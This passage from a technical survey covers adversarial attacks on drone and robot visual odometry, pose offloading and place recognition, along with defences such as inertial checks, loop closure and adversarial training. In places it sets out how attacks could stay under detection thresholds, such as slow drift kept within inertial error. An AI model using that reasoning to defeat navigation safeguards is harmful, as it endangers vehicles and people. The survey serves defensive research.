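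Speed is harder to check, because an accelerometer measures only changes in velocity. In drone tests reported in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026), the position from inertial data alone drifted by about 0.08 m after 4 seconds and 0.25 to 0.30 m after 7, which corresponds to a false acceleration of about 0.01 m/s². If the check takes its starting velocity for each window from the camera, an attack that adds no more than this acceleration stays within the sensor's normal error. The false velocity carries over from one window to the next, so an attack at that limit puts the position about 1 m off after 14 seconds and 4.5 m off after 30. Wheel sensors measure speed directly and would detect the false velocity on a car or a wheeled robot, but they can't be used on a drone.

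The known attacks far exceed this limit. If the patch against TartanVO did tilt the estimated direction of travel by 36°, a drone flying at 5 m/s would appear to gain 2.9 m/s of sideways velocity with no matching accelerometer reading. An inertial check would probably detect the mismatch immediately, provided the drone's velocity estimate was correct before the patch came into view.

### Tampered poses from a remote server

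Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, test a pose check designed specifically to detect slow drift. A virtual-reality headset sends its images and inertial data to a nearby server, which computes the headset's pose and sends it back. Between replies, the headset updates the pose from its own inertial sensor. The attacker controls the server and adds small errors to the returned position, orientation, velocity and sensor corrections. The attack doesn't alter the images or the scene, so the experiment doesn't test whether a visual attack could produce such errors.

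The headset compares each reply with its own recent motion. An autoencoder trained on 100 clean runs processes a summary of the differences, and the headset drops any reply whose summary the autoencoder reconstructs unusually poorly. The inertial estimate would drift if the headset kept dropping replies, so it accepts one after 12 strong anomalies in a row. The check takes about 5 milliseconds per reply.

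The attacker has a fixed probability of tampering with each reply. The table compares the average position and orientation errors without and with the defence. Each figure is the best of ten runs.

| Share of replies altered | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 → 0.40 cm | 0.01° → 0.05° |
| 25% | 10.3 → 0.39 cm | 16.4° → 0.05° |
| 50% | 13.0 → 1.37 cm | 33.9° → 2.2° |
| 75% | 14.3 → 27.8 cm | 49.5° → 23.2° |

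The defence works very well when an attacker alters no more than half of the replies. When 75% are altered, it nearly doubles the position error, which Saha and colleagues attribute to the replies that the headset is forced to accept. An attacker who alters every reply would still get about one in thirteen through.

The attack in this test is also easier to detect than a smooth drift. Altered and unaltered replies alternate at random, so the reported pose jumps back and forth, and the autoencoder can detect the jumps. A patient attacker would alter every reply and increase the error a little each time, so that each reply agreed with the previous one to within the inertial sensor's error. Saha and colleagues did not test this. Their defence also worked against stronger tampering, up to ten times the angle error, but larger errors are easier to detect.

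### What loop closure can repair

Loop closure can remove drift from an attack that no other check detected, because it measures the accumulated error directly. It works particularly well against a constant bias. If every frame adds 0.1° of false yaw, spreading the correction evenly over the loop removes exactly that 0.1° from each frame.

Loop closure corrects a short attack less well than one spread over the whole loop. If a poster adds 6° of rotation error over 60 frames of a 600-frame loop, the attacked frames are off by an average of 0.1° each, but an even correction removes only 0.01° from each frame. The start and end of the path then agree, but the middle remains bent because most of the correction went to frames that had no error.

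Loop closure may also correct drift too late. A drone flying down a corridor can hit a wall before it closes a loop, and a vehicle making a one-way delivery never closes one. Small vehicles may not run loop closure at all. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes loop closure and bundle adjustment as too computationally demanding for real-time control on an ordinary processor, and omits them for trips under 5 m.

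Deliberately turning back to a familiar view may be less demanding. In the drone tests with visual outages, drones that stopped or backed up until the camera saw familiar texture again kept only 2 to 8% of the error they had built up while blind. This might also work after an alarm about a poster, if the poster is not in the earlier view.

### Attacks on place recognition

Loop closure depends on place recognition, which finds the stored image most similar to the current one. Many systems use a neural network to turn each image into a descriptor, a long list of numbers, and look for the closest stored descriptor. An attacker who forges a match can therefore cause a false loop closure.

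The 2025 study *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, by Malone, Claxton and colleagues, overwrote part of the descriptor instead of changing the scene. Values copied from the descriptor of another stored place did the most damage because they made the current place resemble that one, while constant or random values did little. Errors rose steeply once the attack altered 40 to 50% of the descriptor.

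In a separate test, the researchers used FGSM to make small changes to street images to fool one network, MixVPR. The share of images that MixVPR matched to the right place fell from 86.2% to 24.5%, and its mean position error rose from 2.86 to 353.5 m. On the same images, the share that another network, SALAD, matched correctly fell only from 84.8% to 67.9%. The attack used the true locations, so these figures are roughly the most damage one FGSM step could do.

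The study also examined how good an attack detector would have to be by simulating detectors with fixed hit and false-alarm rates. A robot drove through zones where the chance of attack was 10% at one speed and 70% at another. After ten detections, the robot tried both speeds and kept the one with fewer alarms. A detector with a 75% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate roughly halved the mean error. On a campus route, for example, the error of the NetVLAD network fell from 1.44 to 0.57 m.

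The largest error on that route stayed at 81.59 m, even when the detector caught 95% of attacked images. A rare large error may be tolerable for a robot that only looks up its position. In SLAM, one accepted false loop can distort the whole map, so the maximum error matters more than the mean. The simulated detectors also miss at random, which favours the defence. At a 75% detection rate, the chance of missing ten attacked images in a row is about one in a million, but a real detector that a particular pattern can fool would probably miss all ten.

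In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026), Li and Shang attacked place recognition that uses product quantisation, which cuts a descriptor into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a small codebook. A slight change to the image can change which entry is nearest. They tested the attack on ResNet18 with 32-bit codes, with full knowledge of the system and a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel. It reduced the share of correct matches on a Pittsburgh street dataset from 85.2% to 47.1%, compared with 59.6% for PGD. Longer codes helped somewhat, with 54.8% of matches still correct at 64 bits.

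Li and Shang also ran the attack on a ground robot and a drone outdoors, injecting the perturbations into the software once per second. Position errors grew, but the scene contained no altered objects. Neither study passed its false matches to a SLAM system, whose geometric checks might have rejected many of them.

Defences for loop closure are still basic. Ikram and colleagues, who used a textured patch to forge loop closures in 2022, proposed giving friendly robots a database of attacked images so that they could reject the patch. This protects only against known patterns.

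### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data, so that the network learns to give correct answers despite them. For an odometry network with weights $\theta$, it would mean solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_P L\big(f_\theta(A(x,P)),\, y\big)\right],$$

in which the inner step finds the most harmful patch $P$ and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. No published study appears to have done this for an odometry network. The best evidence that it might work comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) trained them on patches placed where they did the most harm, which made the classifiers significantly more robust on small photographs and traffic signs without lowering their accuracy on clean images.

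It is unclear whether adversarial training would protect learned odometry. Li and Shang write that it often fails to protect place recognition, because the system compares continuous descriptors instead of choosing a label. Odometry also has a continuous output.

Another obstacle to adversarial training is the computation it requires, which *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) calls prohibitive for small drones. However, the developer does most of that computation, training the network once before installing it. For TartanVO, ten attack steps per training step would require roughly eleven times as much computation for training.

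In adversarial training, the choice of loss may matter more than the extra computation. Pose networks normally learn from one pair of frames at a time, with a loss such as the per-frame relative pose error. This loss is the same whether yaw errors alternate in sign or all have the same sign, so adversarial training with it could reduce the errors under attack but leave them in the same direction. Training on the error over whole stretches of path, which Nemcovsky and colleagues used to optimise their patch, would penalise the consistent bias directly.
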